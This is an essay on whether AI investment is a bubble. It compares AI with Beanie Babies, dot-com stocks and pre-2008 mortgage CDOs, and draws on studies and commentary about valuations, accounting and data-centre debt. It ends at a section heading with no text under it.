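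Anthropic's shares rose briefly when they began trading, but by the fourth trading day they had fallen below the offering price, according to a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng. Anthropic's prospects are unlikely to have changed much in four days, so some early buyers may well have bought because they expected a quick rise. However, the largest technology companies' shares also swung sharply at the time, and investors may have become more pessimistic about AI as a whole.

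### Shares in private AI companies

A company's shares have more in common with a retired Beanie Baby before it lists on a stock exchange than afterwards. The company controls the supply, because it decides when to issue shares and often has a say in who may own them. A fast-growing AI lab usually pays no dividend, outsiders see few of its accounts, and the best guide to the price is what the last buyer paid. People who think the price is too high have almost no way to bet against it.

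Employees and early investors can still sell the shares they hold. In such a secondary sale, the money goes to the seller, not the company. An intermediary can also put a block of shares into a separate company and sell slices of that company to people who could not have bought the shares directly. There may be a fee at each layer. If a buyer pays $10,000 for a slice, including a $500 up-front fee, the shares have to rise by more than 5 per cent for the buyer to break even. To get their money back, most buyers of slices also need the shares to be listed on a stock exchange or someone else to buy their slice, much as a toy collector needed another buyer.

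In August 2025 a proposed secondary sale would have valued OpenAI at $500 billion, up from $300 billion in March, Edwards reports. An increase of two-thirds in five months looks like the kind that attracts greater fools, but buyers could have justified much of it by revenue growth. The JPMorgan analyst also estimated that OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown by 30 per cent since June alone.

A buyer can plan to resell without overpaying. Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies intending to sell them within some years, but a fund that pays no more than fundamental value has paid nothing extra for the chance to resell. Buyers are a worry if they pay more than fundamental value and would refuse to do so if they couldn't resell. Some buyers of private AI shares probably fit that description, particularly those who bought stakes through intermediaries and knew little about the company's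 accounts, but the valuations alone can't show how many.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a Beanie Baby, even an overpriced AI share carries a claim on profits. If those profits are large enough, the last person to hold the share will do well without finding another buyer. Someone who paid $30 for a Beanie Baby can recover the money only by reselling it, because the toy itself is worth $5.

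The toy also had almost no business users. The closest was McDonald's, which gave away miniature versions with children's meals, 100 million of them in ten days in 1997, according to The Hustle. Companies that buy AI services use them in their work. They may sign up for fear of falling behind their rivals, much as collectors feared missing a toy before it was retired, but they do not build up a stock of tokens to resell. Beanie Baby prices collapsed partly because owners had kept so many of the toys unused and put them back on the market as soon as confidence failed.

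Chips last longer than tokens, and a failed AI company's chips could flood the second-hand market as the toys did. But chips are scarce for a different reason. If Warner's profit figure is right, all of Ty's costs came to about $1.25 a toy, and the company could have made more of any design whenever it liked. It kept them scarce on purpose. Chip suppliers have every reason to sell more. Buyers are short of chips because production has not kept up with orders, rather than because of a supplier's announcement, and new production can end the shortage.

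The low cost of the toys also limited the damage. Most of the money that late collectors lost had gone to earlier owners. Money spent on data centres pays for construction, equipment and power, much of which will have been wasted if customers never need the capacity. The comparison with Beanie Babies therefore understates how much AI investment could waste.

eBay did better than the collectors. Users traded $541 million of goods on the site in the first quarter of 1999, up from $307 million in the quarter before, even though the craze had passed its peak by Bissonnette's dating. In its report for that quarter, eBay still warned investors about "fads", but it no longer mentioned Beanie Babies. It could lose the toy speculators because people were using the site to sell so many other things. A chip company or AI lab that loses its speculative customers will likewise depend on how many others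 it has.

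## Dot-com stocks, and the case that AI is a real technology at the wrong price

eBay's own shares belonged to a much larger boom. In the late 1990s investors bought into hundreds of young internet companies, most of which listed on Nasdaq, an American stock exchange. The Nasdaq Composite index rose nearly sevenfold between the start of 1995 and 10 March 2000, when it closed at 5,048.62. By October 2002 it had fallen 78 per cent to 1,114, its level of August 1996, according to Pastor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*. Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*, put the loss of market value at $4.4 trillion.

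People now shop, work and talk to one another over the internet, much as the optimists of 1999 expected. Many economists who call AI a bubble have this precedent in mind. They think AI will make the economy more productive but that investors are overpaying for it.

### Shoppers and shareholders

Pets.com sold pet supplies online and Webvan delivered groceries. Their customers received real goods, often for less than it cost to supply them. Suppose an online shop spends $20 on a bag of dog food and its delivery, and charges $15. The shareholders pay the other $5 because they expect the company to win most of the market and raise its prices later. Pets.com closed in November 2000, nine months after going public, and its shareholders lost nearly all their money.

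Goldfarb and colleagues call this strategy "Get Big Fast". Its supporters believed that the first company to attract a mass of users would be hard to dislodge and would have lower costs than smaller rivals. There was little evidence that this was true of most internet businesses, and Goldfarb and colleagues model how venture capitalists came to believe it anyway. In their model, each investor has some private evidence about whether a start-up should grow fast or stay small, and can see what the others fund but not why. After several in a row have backed fast growth, the next one assumes they know something and does the same, even if their own evidence points the other way. From then on, every new investment looks like further support for the strategy but adds no information. The mistake can last for years because the results take that long to arrive.

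Nobody in that model needs to resell to a greater fool. The investors want future profits and misjudge how to get them.

Online grocers show how much strategy mattered. Webvan raced to be the first mover. *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, in strategy+business, describes how FreshDirect, a New York company that sold groceries online to similar customers, worked on its supply chain and expanded slowly from one site in Queens. FreshDirect was still in business after Webvan had failed. People did want to buy groceries online, but the demand could not support what Webvan had spent to meet it.

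### What shareholders paid for

Some of the best evidence that investors overpaid for dot-com shares does not depend on anyone's forecast of profits.

Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied companies that switched to internet-related names, such as those ending in ".com". Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares rose about 74 percentage points more than the rest of the market's performance would have predicted. The extra gain was similar whether a company did a lot of business on the internet or very little, and it did not fade afterwards.

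Buyers were paying for the association with the internet. A new name might be worth something if it signals a new strategy, but it is hard to see why it should be worth as much to a company with almost no internet business as to one with a lot. The study doesn't show whether buyers believed the name would bring profits or only that other buyers would like it. While the gain lasted, someone who bought for the second reason could sell without a loss.

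Palm is an even clearer case. It made hand-held computers and belonged to 3Com, a profitable maker of network equipment. On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold about 5 per cent of Palm to the public. It also announced that it would give the rest to its own shareholders before the end of the year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Investors who wanted Palm could therefore buy it directly, or buy 3Com and get both Palm shares within months and a stake in 3Com's other business.

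After the first day of trading, a Palm share cost $95.06 and a 3Com share $81.81. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, worked out what those prices implied for the rest of 3Com, using the more exact ratio of 1.525:

value of the rest of 3Com, per share = $81.81 − (1.525 × $95.06) = $81.81 − $144.97 = −$63.16

Across all 3Com shares, that came to minus $22 billion for a profitable business that held more than $10 a share in cash and securities. Newspapers explained the anomaly the next day, but the figure took 47 trading days to turn positive for the first time.

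You can tell the prices were wrong without knowing what Palm was worth, because anyone who wanted Palm's future profits could get them for far less by buying 3Com. The small risk that 3Com would call off the handover could hardly explain a gap of $63. People who bought Palm directly either hadn't noticed the cheaper route or didn't care because they meant to sell within days.

The trading records fit both explanations. Lamont and Thaler found 18 similar sales between 1996 and 2000, and in six of them, all technology companies, the parent's other business had a clearly negative value. In those six, about 38 per cent of the new company's tradable shares changed hands on an average day. Half of that trading was dealers passing shares along, so the typical investor held the shares for about five trading days, compared with about thirty for the parent companies' shares. One would expect such short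 holding periods from buyers who hoped to find a greater fool. But individuals owned more of the new shares than of the parents' shares, and many of them may not have known about the alternative.

Sceptics could have corrected the price by selling Palm short, but they found few shares to borrow. Investors could bet on a fall through options, which didn't require borrowing shares. Two weeks after the sale, option prices implied a value of about $39 for Palm, while the shares traded at $55. Lamont traded on some of these gaps and made money.

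At their peak, the Palm shares sold to the public were worth $2.5 billion, a tiny fraction of the trillions that investors lost. Ofek and Richardson (2003), in *DotCom Mania*, found signs of the same conditions across internet shares as a whole. In February 2000 internet shares were harder to borrow than other shares, and sceptics had already sold more of them short. Institutions such as pension funds held 26 per cent of the typical internet company, compared with 40 per cent of other companies. New internet shares also rose most on their first day when large trades, which are usually between institutions, were rare. The median gain was 125 per cent in those cases and 27 per cent in the others.

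When a company first lists its shares, its founders, staff and early backers usually agree not to sell for some months, a period called the lock-up. Ofek and Richardson studied 305 internet companies and found that their shares fell by about 8.6 per cent, relative to other internet shares, in the three to four weeks around the end of the lock-up. Everyone knew that date in advance, so in a well-functioning market it should have made little difference to the price. The fall suggests that insiders had been less optimistic than the investors setting the price, and that their opinion affected it only once they could sell.

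The paper's headline figure, a long-run effect of up to 33 per cent, needs care because most of it comes from a comparison with how fast such shares had been rising before. In the six months after a lock-up ended, they roughly kept pace with other internet shares instead of beating them.

Ofek and Richardson also think the end of the lock-ups helps explain the crash. By the summer of 2000 insiders had become free to sell almost $300 billion of shares, and the index of internet shares fell from 1,030 to 430 in March and April alone. The timing fits their explanation, although insiders might have sold heavily that spring for the same reasons as everyone else.

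### Could the prices have been right?

Pastor and Veronesi deny that the evidence proves a bubble. Their argument starts from a standard formula for a share whose dividend grows at a steady rate for ever:

price = next year's dividend ÷ (required return − growth rate)

Suppose a share will pay a $1 dividend next year and investors require a return of 10 per cent a year. If they are sure the dividend will grow by 5 per cent a year, the share is worth $1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $20. If they instead think growth is equally likely to be 2 or 8 per cent, the average is still 5 per cent, but the share is worth $12.50 in one case and $50 in the other, which averages $31.25. Uncertainty raises the price by more than half because fast growth adds much more value than slow growth removes. If investors then learn that growth will be 2 per cent, the price falls by 60 per cent. That would look like a bubble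 bursting, even though nobody had paid too much given what they knew at the time.

In the paper's illustration, a share costs 50 times its dividend and investors require a return of 20 per cent a year. If they are certain about growth, they must expect dividends to grow by 18 per cent a year for ever to justify the price. If they are uncertain, and think any rate between about 6 and 20 per cent equally likely, an average of 13 per cent is enough. This makes the high price look more reasonable, but about a third of that price comes from the luckiest 1 per cent of outcomes, in which dividends grow by almost 20 per cent a year for ever and the company eventually outgrows the whole economy.

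The paper's full model is more careful because it lets competition end a company's unusual profits at a random date. Using this model, Pastor and Veronesi conclude that the uncertainty needed to explain Nasdaq prices in March 2000 was "high but plausible". Their main evidence is that the same amount of uncertainty would make prices about as volatile as they were. But we would also expect volatile prices if speculators kept changing their minds.

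Uncertainty can't explain Palm either, because it would have raised the value of the Palm shares inside 3Com just as much as the value of those outside. Pastor and Veronesi accept that some investors behaved irrationally and argue only that irrationality isn't necessary to explain the general level of prices. Nobody has proved them wrong on that narrower point. It seems likely that some buyers in 1999 were making reasonable bets on an uncertain technology while others were buying whatever was going up.

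Goldfarb and colleagues followed start-ups that had sent business plans to one venture capital firm between 1998 and 2002, whether or not they got any money. Close to half were still in business after five years (48 per cent, according to VentureBeat's *Only half of bubble era companies out of business*). That is below the two-thirds usual for new manufacturers, but no worse than in other industries when they were new. Companies that raised money from private investors were no more likely to survive than those that did not. Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that there may even have been too few internet companies, because people with good ideas for small businesses stayed out, believing that only very large companies could succeed.

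Shareholders could lose most of their money even when a company survived. Cisco, which made network equipment, was still a large company after the crash, but its shares had lost 80 per cent of their value. When investors bought mattered more than whether the company survived. Goldfarb and colleagues cite a study of more than 435 internet companies backed by venture capital, in which each dollar invested between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001. Nearly all of the gain came from a few investments made by 1997.

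### The gap between AI spending and AI profits

Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and his fellow economist Ryan Cummings applied this history to AI in *The New York Times* in October 2025, and at greater length in Bernstein's newsletter, econjared. They define a bubble as investment in an asset that stays out of line with the profit the asset could plausibly earn. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta planned $335 billion of capital expenditure that year, and only a small part of their profits came from AI. AI might well transform the economy, as railways and the internet did, but it would have to do so soon enough and profitably enough to recoup that spending.

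The journalist Derek Thompson (2025) gives a rough measure of the gap, citing an estimate by the investor and writer Azeem Azhar that spending on AI data centres in 2025 was about $400 billion and AI revenue about $60 billion, or between six and seven to one. The ratio was about four to one in the telecoms boom of the 1990s and about two to one for the American railways of the 1870s. A fast-growing industry looks worse than a mature one on this measure, because a data centre built this year earns most of its revenue later. Azhar himself does not seem to find the ratios damning. Krugman (2026), in *bubbel trubbel*, a published conversation with Bernstein and the Harvard economist Jason Furman, mentions Azhar as someone with many reasons why AI valuations make sense.

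Bernstein and Cummings say the best academic explanation of the AI bubble is a later paper by Pastor and Veronesi, from 2009. It showed that investors can be right to put large sums into a new technology before anyone knows what it will earn, because those who wait may miss the gains. But if investors are right to do so, they are not paying more than fundamental value, and AI is not a bubble as most economists use the word. The spending could still be wasted. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) draws a more modest lesson from the same work, that AI shares will become cheaper relative to profits as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. The models cannot predict when that will happen or whether it will end badly.

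By November 2026 Bernstein was calling AI "probably a bubble". He told Krugman that he and Cummings had since roughly estimated the gap, that others had too, and that most people now agreed with the diagnosis.

Krugman was less sure, but he raised what may be the most important lesson of the dot-com years. The internet was a major technology, but the companies that spent the most on it captured few of the gains, most of which went to its users and to companies that came later.

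Furman explained why AI might follow the same path. Google ended up with about 90 per cent of the search market and Facebook became the network everyone had to join, but nothing similar seems to tie people to one AI model. He pointed out that if a customer complains to Anthropic's Claude about high bills, it may suggest trying ChatGPT and explain how to move their files. As models improve, older ones also become good enough for most purposes. "Get Big Fast" failed for many dot-coms because being first did not keep competitors out, and if Furman is right, AI labs have the same problem. They would have to keep spending to stay ahead and might never be able to raise prices.

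He also gave two reasons for doubting his own argument. The first is that he decided in April 2017 that Tesla was a bubble, because it was worth more than Ford or General Motors but made a tiny fraction as many cars. Its shares have since risen by about 2,000 per cent. The second is that even a small chance of an enormous success can justify a high price, which is Pastor and Veronesi's argument in everyday language. If Anthropic would be worth $20 trillion in a world where it dominated the economy, a 9 per cent chance of that world would justify its first-day value of $1.76 trillion, even if the company were otherwise worth nothing.

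This argument can support almost any price for a single company, but it is harder to apply to all of them at once, because two labs cannot both dominate the same market. If the chances of dominance implied by the labs' valuations add up to more than 100 per cent, at least one lab is overvalued.

In *This Is Worse Than The Dot Com Bubble* (2026), the technology writer Ed Zitron says he thinks the comparison with the dot-com boom is too favourable to AI. He had just been to the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas, where he saw robots that their makers did not plan to sell and many products that were essentially relabelled chatbots. The computer maker Lenovo hired the Sphere, a giant arena, to present an assistant that summarised notifications and suggested presents for children. Zitron says other products had been able to do such things for years.

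If most AI products were like this, AI would be worse than the dot-coms, since Pets.com customers did get their dog food. But Zitron's examples come from a trade show, where companies show off gadgets to journalists. They are poor evidence of what most AI products are like, and we can learn little from them about the coding agents that software companies were already paying for.

### Profitable spenders and price-to-earnings ratios

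The most common reply to Bernstein and Cummings is that today's big spenders already make a lot of money. They quote the Bloomberg columnist Nir Kaissar, who looked at the "Magnificent Seven", the technology companies that dominate the American market, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Their return on equity, a year's profit as a share of the money shareholders have in the business, was 68 per cent, more than double that of the eight leading companies at the height of the dot-com boom.

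Share prices also look lower relative to profits. A price-to-earnings ratio is the price of a share divided by the company's yearly profit per share, so a buyer at a ratio of 20 pays $20 for each dollar of yearly profit. In late 1999 the ratio for the Nasdaq was above 200. In late 2025 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, traded at 23 times the profits that analysts expected for the coming year, according to Wikipedia's article on the AI bubble. If prices stayed the same, profits would have to grow tenfold to bring a ratio of 200 down to 20, but only 15 per cent to bring down a ratio of 23. Prices and profits have both changed since, so 23 is only a rough guide to late 2026, but a difference of a few points would hardly affect the contrast.

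The contrast is misleading for other reasons. Companies that lose money can push up the ratio for a whole index. In an index of two companies, each worth $100 billion, one might earn $5 billion and the other lose $4 billion. The profitable company would trade at 20 times its earnings, but the index would trade at 200 times, because investors would be paying $200 billion for a combined profit of $1 billion. The Nasdaq of 1999 was full of companies that lost money. The S&P 500 includes banks, food makers and oil companies, whose lower ratios can hide expensive AI shares. The S&P 500 also leaves out AI labs that are still private.

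Accounting rules also make profits look better during a building boom. If a hyperscaler spends $10 billion on chips and expects them to last five years, it deducts only $2 billion from its profits each year, while the chip company counts the whole $10 billion as revenue at once. This raises the two companies' combined profits and lowers the price-to-earnings ratio of an index that holds both, before any customer has paid for what the chips produce.

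Bernstein and Cummings answer Kaissar that, apart from Nvidia, the seven companies owed almost all of their profit growth to advertising, ordinary cloud services and online shopping. Amazon's chief executive, for example, had spoken of tens of billions of dollars of AI revenue over several years, while the company takes in hundreds of billions every year. The companies' profits therefore show that they can afford to invest in AI, but not that the investment will pay off.

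Their other example confuses the growth of Microsoft's AI services with that of Azure, its cloud business. They say that AI contributed 13 percentage points to Azure's growth, and call this a tiny fraction of a total of 157 per cent. Microsoft told investors in January 2025 that its AI services had grown by 157 per cent. Azure as a whole grew by 31 per cent, so AI supplied about two-fifths of its growth. These figures measure revenue rather than profit, but they show that AI was already a substantial part of at least one big spender's business.

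The buyers have changed too. Krugman remembers bars in the late 1990s that showed financial news instead of sport, and sees no such popular obsession now. Established companies are doing most of the spending. Bernstein and Cummings doubt that small investors trade enough to explain a large and lasting error in AI share prices. Professional investors can also make such errors, or knowingly hold shares they consider too expensive. *Is the AI industry in a bubble?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that 54 per cent of the fund managers in a Bank of America survey in October 2025 said AI shares were in a bubble, up from 41 per cent a month earlier. The figures don't show how many of them had sold.

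The reply that profitable companies are paying for AI has also weakened since 2025, when the largest companies could cover most of their spending with cash from their other businesses. By November 2026, Krugman noted, that cash was no longer enough, and Bernstein counted the amount of new borrowing among his main worries. When a company wastes its own profits on data centres, the loss falls on its shareholders, who at least stood to gain if the bet paid off. Lenders who help pay for them can also lose money, but without the same prospect of gain.

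## Mortgage CDOs, and the case that AI's weakness lies in its financing

Investors who financed American home loans before 2008 also had little to gain and a lot to lose. Many never dealt with a home buyer and instead bought bonds with the highest credit rating, among the worst of which were tranches of mortgage CDOs. As AI companies borrow more, some investors now think the mortgage market of those years is a better guide to AI's weaknesses than the dot-com boom.

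### How risky mortgages became top-rated bonds

A bank that makes a home loan can wait decades for repayment, or sell the loan and lend the money again. In the years before 2008, Wall Street banks bought such loans by the thousand and moved them into special-purpose vehicles, separate companies set up to own assets and borrow against them. Each vehicle sold bonds and repaid them from the home buyers' monthly payments. The bonds were divided into ranked claims called tranches. The vehicle paid the senior tranche first, and the junior tranche took the first losses.

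*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) uses two loans to show how pooling risky loans and selling tranches of the pool creates a safe bond. Each loan pays $1 unless it defaults, in which case it pays nothing, and the chance of default is 10 per cent. A vehicle owns both loans and sells two tranches that promise $1 each. The junior tranche pays only if neither loan defaults, while the senior tranche pays unless both do.

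If the defaults are independent, the chance of both is 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. If they always coincide, the chance is 10 per cent, and the senior tranche is as risky as the loans.

| | Defaults are independent | Defaults always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the senior tranche fails | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that the junior tranche fails | 19% | 10% |
| Average payment on the senior tranche | $0.99 | $0.90 |
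| Average payment on the junior tranche | $0.81 | $0.90 |
| Average payment on both together | $1.80 | $1.80 |

The loans are equally risky in both columns, and together the tranches pay $1.80 on average either way. Whether the loans default together only changes who bears the losses. Ignoring interest, an investor who pays 99 cents for the senior tranche because they think the defaults are independent has overpaid by 9 cents if the defaults coincide. This is true even if they planned to keep the bond until it paid.

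The middle and junior tranches were harder to sell. The middle tranches were often rated BBB, near the bottom of what cautious investors will buy. Banks collected these from many mortgage vehicles, put them into a new vehicle called a mortgage CDO, and divided its payments into tranches again. Rating agencies gave the CDO's senior tranches their top rating, AAA. Some banks then did the same with leftover CDO tranches, which produced a "CDO-squared".

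Pooling and tranching a second time appears to work just as well. In the two-loan example, a junior tranche has a 19 per cent chance of failing. If a bank pools two such tranches from separate pairs of loans, a senior claim on that pool has only a 3.6 per cent chance of failing, provided that all the defaults are independent. The senior claim therefore looks safer than any of the original loans.

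But small errors in estimating the loans' risk become large errors in estimating the risk of a bond two steps removed from them. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 vehicles, each holding 100 bonds with a 5 per cent chance of default over five years. The senior tranche of each vehicle qualified for AAA. They then pooled the 40 middle tranches, and the middle tranche of that second pool also qualified for AAA. When they raised the chance of default to 10 per cent, the expected payment fell by 0.01 per cent on the original senior tranches and by half on the middle tranche of the second pool.

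### The losses on AAA bonds

The actual losses followed the same pattern. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) found that AAA-rated mortgage bonds without a government-backed guarantee had lost only 2.3 per cent on average by 2013. AAA bonds backed by subprime loans, which are made to people with weak credit histories, had lost 0.42 per cent, according to a figure from the paper quoted in *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018) on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. Losses on all the mortgage bonds studied, whatever their rating, were less than $350 billion, or about 6.5 per cent, according to NBER's summary of the paper, *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*.

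Ospina and Uhlig conclude that AAA bonds did "ok" and that the agencies had overrated them only modestly. That is a little generous. Coval and colleagues' paper includes figures from the rating agency Fitch that put an AAA corporate bond's chance of defaulting within ten years at 0.19 per cent. A loss of 2.3 per cent is small for a housing crash, but much more than buyers would have expected from the rating. The 2.3 per cent also excludes the losses of investors who had to sell at panic prices in 2008.

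CDOs did far worse. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) identified 727 CDOs of the kind at the centre of the crisis, which banks had issued between 1999 and 2007 for a total of $641 billion. The paper estimates that $420 billion of that, or 65 per cent, would be lost. Senior AAA-rated tranches lost 55 per cent on average, and lower-rated tranches lost more than 90 per cent.

The same housing crash therefore cost holders of one kind of AAA bond less than 1 per cent of their money and holders of another more than half. Cordell and colleagues attribute the difference to how much mortgage loss each kind could absorb. With a typical pool of subprime mortgages, the AAA bonds lost nothing until losses on the pool passed 23 per cent, but losses of 8 per cent would wipe out the BBB bonds. If the BBB bonds all failed together, a CDO made of them would be worthless, including its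 AAA tranches. In early 2007 most forecasters expected losses of 3 to 5 per cent, so the AAA mortgage bonds could survive five to eight times the forecast losses, while the CDOs could be worthless at about twice the forecast.

Rating agencies thought the BBB bonds would not all fail together. They treated a CDO as diversified if it held bonds from several banks. But each bank had already mixed loans from across the country, and most of the loans were made in the same few years, so one bank's bonds were much like another's.

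The bonds could get into trouble even while house prices were rising. Cordell and colleagues cite a 2005 study by the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which found that new BBB subprime bonds risked a lower rating if house-price growth slowed to 5 per cent a year. They compare CDOs made of such bonds to the internet shares of the 1990s, because both needed growth that could not last. Fitch's analysts told investors in March 2007 that their model assumed steadily rising house prices and would break down completely if prices fell by 1 or 2 per cent a year for long.

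### What CDO buyers paid for

Most outside buyers of AAA tranches wanted a safe income. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress set up, reported that foreign investors wanted debt that was almost as safe as American government bonds but paid slightly more. Bank regulations added to the demand by requiring banks to hold only half as much capital (their owners' money) against AAA securities as against other investment-grade securities.

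These investors relied on ratings because they could not easily check thousands of loans themselves. According to Coval and colleagues, about 60 per cent of the world's structured securities (bonds built from pools of debts) were rated AAA, compared with less than 1 per cent of corporate bonds. Issuers paid for the ratings, which gave agencies a reason to be lenient. In April 2007 one analyst wrote to a colleague that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". But investors paid full price for AAA-rated securities, so most of them must have believed the ratings.

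Buyers also made a subtler mistake by relying on ratings, which measure how likely a bond is to fail but not whether it would fail in good times or bad. Suppose two bonds each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, one if a hurricane hits Florida and the other if the whole economy collapses. The second should be cheaper, because its owner would lose money just when their other investments were also doing badly. A senior tranche of a large pool is like the second bond, since it fails only if many borrowers default at once. Coval and colleagues call such tranches "economic catastrophe bonds" and argue that buyers received far too little extra interest for that risk. The ratings would have misled buyers even if every estimated chance of default had been correct.

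Few of these outside buyers needed to resell at a higher price, so the resale component of the price was close to zero. They overpaid because they misjudged the risk, and lenders who finance data centres could make the same mistake.

### When CDOs bought CDOs

Toward the end of the boom, many of the buyers were new CDOs, which bought the pieces that nobody else wanted. Fortune (2010) quotes reporters from the investigative newsroom ProPublica, who found that the mortgage CDO market more than doubled between 2005 and 2006, to $226 billion, even as investors began to leave.

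ProPublica's *Banks’ Self-Dealing Super-Charged Financial Crisis* calls CDOs' purchases of other CDOs "fake demand". By 2007 CDOs were buying 67 per cent of the riskier slices of other CDOs, up from 36 per cent three years earlier. In 85 cases during 2006 and 2007, two CDOs bought pieces of each other's unsold inventory. Nearly half of the CDOs that Merrill Lynch sponsored in the last two years of the boom bought large amounts of other Merrill CDOs. CJR, a journalism review, repeats ProPublica's main numbers.

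The FCIC titled one section of its chapter on CDOs "We created the investor". It found that the banks arranging the deals increasingly kept the senior tranches, while other CDOs bought the middle ones. Hedge funds bought the riskiest, and some of them were using complex trading strategies rather than simply betting that homeowners would pay.

Cordell and colleagues traced individual bonds and reached a similar conclusion. Between 58 and 74 per cent of the value of CDO tranches rated BBB to AA (one step below AAA) went into other CDOs. The researchers also show how one bond could end up in many CDOs. A CDO could take on a mortgage bond's risk without owning it by selling a credit default swap, a contract in which the seller collects a regular fee and pays out if the borrower defaults. Banks turned $64 billion of BBB subprime bonds into $140 billion of CDO collateral in this way.

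This helps explain how CDOs could lose $420 billion, more than all the mortgage bonds in Ospina and Uhlig's study lost. When a CDO lost money on a swap, whoever had bought the insurance gained the same amount. When one CDO held part of another, a single loss could appear in both. The $420 billion is a fair measure of CDOs' poor performance but not of the overall loss of wealth.

Growth in the CDO market, like Ty's record sales of Beanie Babies, was poor evidence of what outsiders thought the product was worth. Critics see a similar problem today with chip companies that help finance their own customers.

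### Did the insiders know?

If bankers knew the CDOs were bad, this was mainly a case of deception, and we can learn less from it about honest lenders to AI companies. Some evidence suggests they did know. In December 2006, a manager at a rating agency called the CDO market a "monster" and hoped that he and his colleagues would be rich and retired before the "house of cards" fell. In July 2007, Chuck Prince, the head of Citigroup, said that the easy credit would end at some point, but that his bank was "still dancing".

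The banks' losses suggest that they did not see how bad the CDOs were. Cordell and colleagues compared different banks' CDOs after allowing for age, structure and contents. If bankers had been knowingly selling bad CDOs to their clients, the worst ones should have come from Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank, which were betting against mortgages. Instead they came from Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Bear Stearns and UBS, which had often kept the senior tranches themselves. Citigroup wrote off $34.1 billion on such securities and UBS $21.8 billion.

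However, a bank can lose heavily on a deal after its staff have collected their bonuses for it, so its losses don't show what the staff believed. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, avoid this problem by examining the homes that mid-level managers in the mortgage securities business bought and sold for themselves from 2004 to 2006. On average these managers neither timed the market well nor bought cautiously, and some groups increased their exposure to housing. People who expect house prices to crash don't usually do that. A few insiders clearly had doubts, but most seem to have made the same mistake as their customers.

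### The parallel that investors draw with AI

John Authers, a Bloomberg columnist, made the financing case in a July 2026 column that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished. He thinks comparisons with 1999 had been oddly comforting, because the recession after the dot-com crash was mild, the internet survived, and AI shares look cheaper relative to profits than internet shares did. But if companies have borrowed too much against overvalued assets, a crash leads to forced sales and bankruptcies. "For houses then, read data centers now", he writes. If demand for what data centres produce is too low, their lenders could end up like those who lent to homeowners who couldn't pay.

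Authers suggests watching credit default swaps, which can insure against default by a single company as well as by a mortgage bond. In late 2025, insuring $10 million of debt issued by Oracle, a hyperscaler that has borrowed heavily, cost $125,000 a year, or 1.25 per cent, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in DSHR's Blog (2025). By July 2026 the insurance cost more than at any point in the 2008 crisis. An analyst at the bank Société Générale calculated that the price implied a chance of default of more than 16 per cent. He also found that the average hyperscaler, previously two-thirds less likely to default than the average investment-grade company, had become about 80 per cent more likely to default.

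Sellers of this insurance want to be paid for taking risk, so the price implies a higher chance of default than they expect. Authers points out that Oracle also pulls up the average. But the change is large, and it shows that lenders are asking questions that CDO buyers mostly left to the rating agencies. Authers thinks it is healthy that credit investors now have more say over AI spending than shareholders do. He also says that predicting a full repeat of 2008 would be hyperbole, and that AI revenues have so far been spectacular.

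He and other writers who draw this parallel worry most about secrecy, heavy borrowing and the need to keep finding new loans.

The investor Vitaliy Katsenelson, whom Authers quotes, worries about who holds the debt. He writes in *Today's Market = 1999 Capex + 2008 Credit* that much of the money for data centres goes through opaque special-purpose vehicles, and that Wall Street sells the resulting investments to pension funds and insurance companies. Ed Zitron, in *The Subprime Data Center Crisis*, calls these vehicles "the AI bubble's CDOs" because they too borrow from investors, sometimes in tranches, and repay them in order of priority.

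Zitron's comparison leaves out the repackaging that did most of the damage in 2008. A mortgage CDO pooled slices of many other pools, and its rating depended on an estimate of how likely those slices were to fail together. A data-centre vehicle often owns one project with one main tenant, so a lender who can read the lease has the much simpler task of judging whether that tenant will pay. Outsiders, however, often can't see the contracts. By contrast, Cordell and colleagues found that anyone with the right data and software could trace almost every CDO back to its mortgages, though few investors did.

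The two-loan example still applies to an investor who buys the debt of ten such vehicles. Zitron estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic use at least 70 per cent of the computing capacity of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. If most of the rent depends on those two companies, the ten data centres are not independent risks, even if each is in a different state. An investor might repeat the rating agencies' mistake of treating linked risks as independent, even with debt much simpler than a CDO.

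*No Ed Zitron, AI bond issuance is not AI’s "Subprime Mortgage Crisis"* (Notes on the Crises, 2026) rejects Zitron's analogy altogether and argues that it would not hold even if companies abandoned their half-built data centres.

Borrowing turns a modest disappointment into a large loss. If a company builds a $10 billion data centre with $8 billion of debt, a 20 per cent fall in its value wipes out everything the owners put in, and the lenders bear any further loss. Long contracts for compute have a similar effect, because the bill stays the same even if revenue falls short. Katsenelson quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warning that if the company bought enough compute for $1 trillion of revenue and took in only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Katsenelson concludes that Amodei has to make such bets blind. But Amodei was describing the risk of buying that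 much compute, which is also a reason to buy less.

The last worry is that a borrower may need a new loan before the old one has paid for itself. A company that owes $10 billion at 5 per cent pays $500 million a year in interest. If lenders become nervous and will renew the loan only at 8 per cent, it pays $800 million, even though its customers are no worse than before. The higher bill makes default more likely, which makes lenders more nervous still. Authers describes a vicious cycle like this in 2008 that ended with companies unable to borrow at all. Fortune (2025) reports that Alex Davis, an investor who has backed many AI companies, expects a "significant financing crisis" in 2027 or 2028. He is thinking mainly of developers who build data centres before finding anyone to use them.

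### Is AI four times the size of the subprime bubble?

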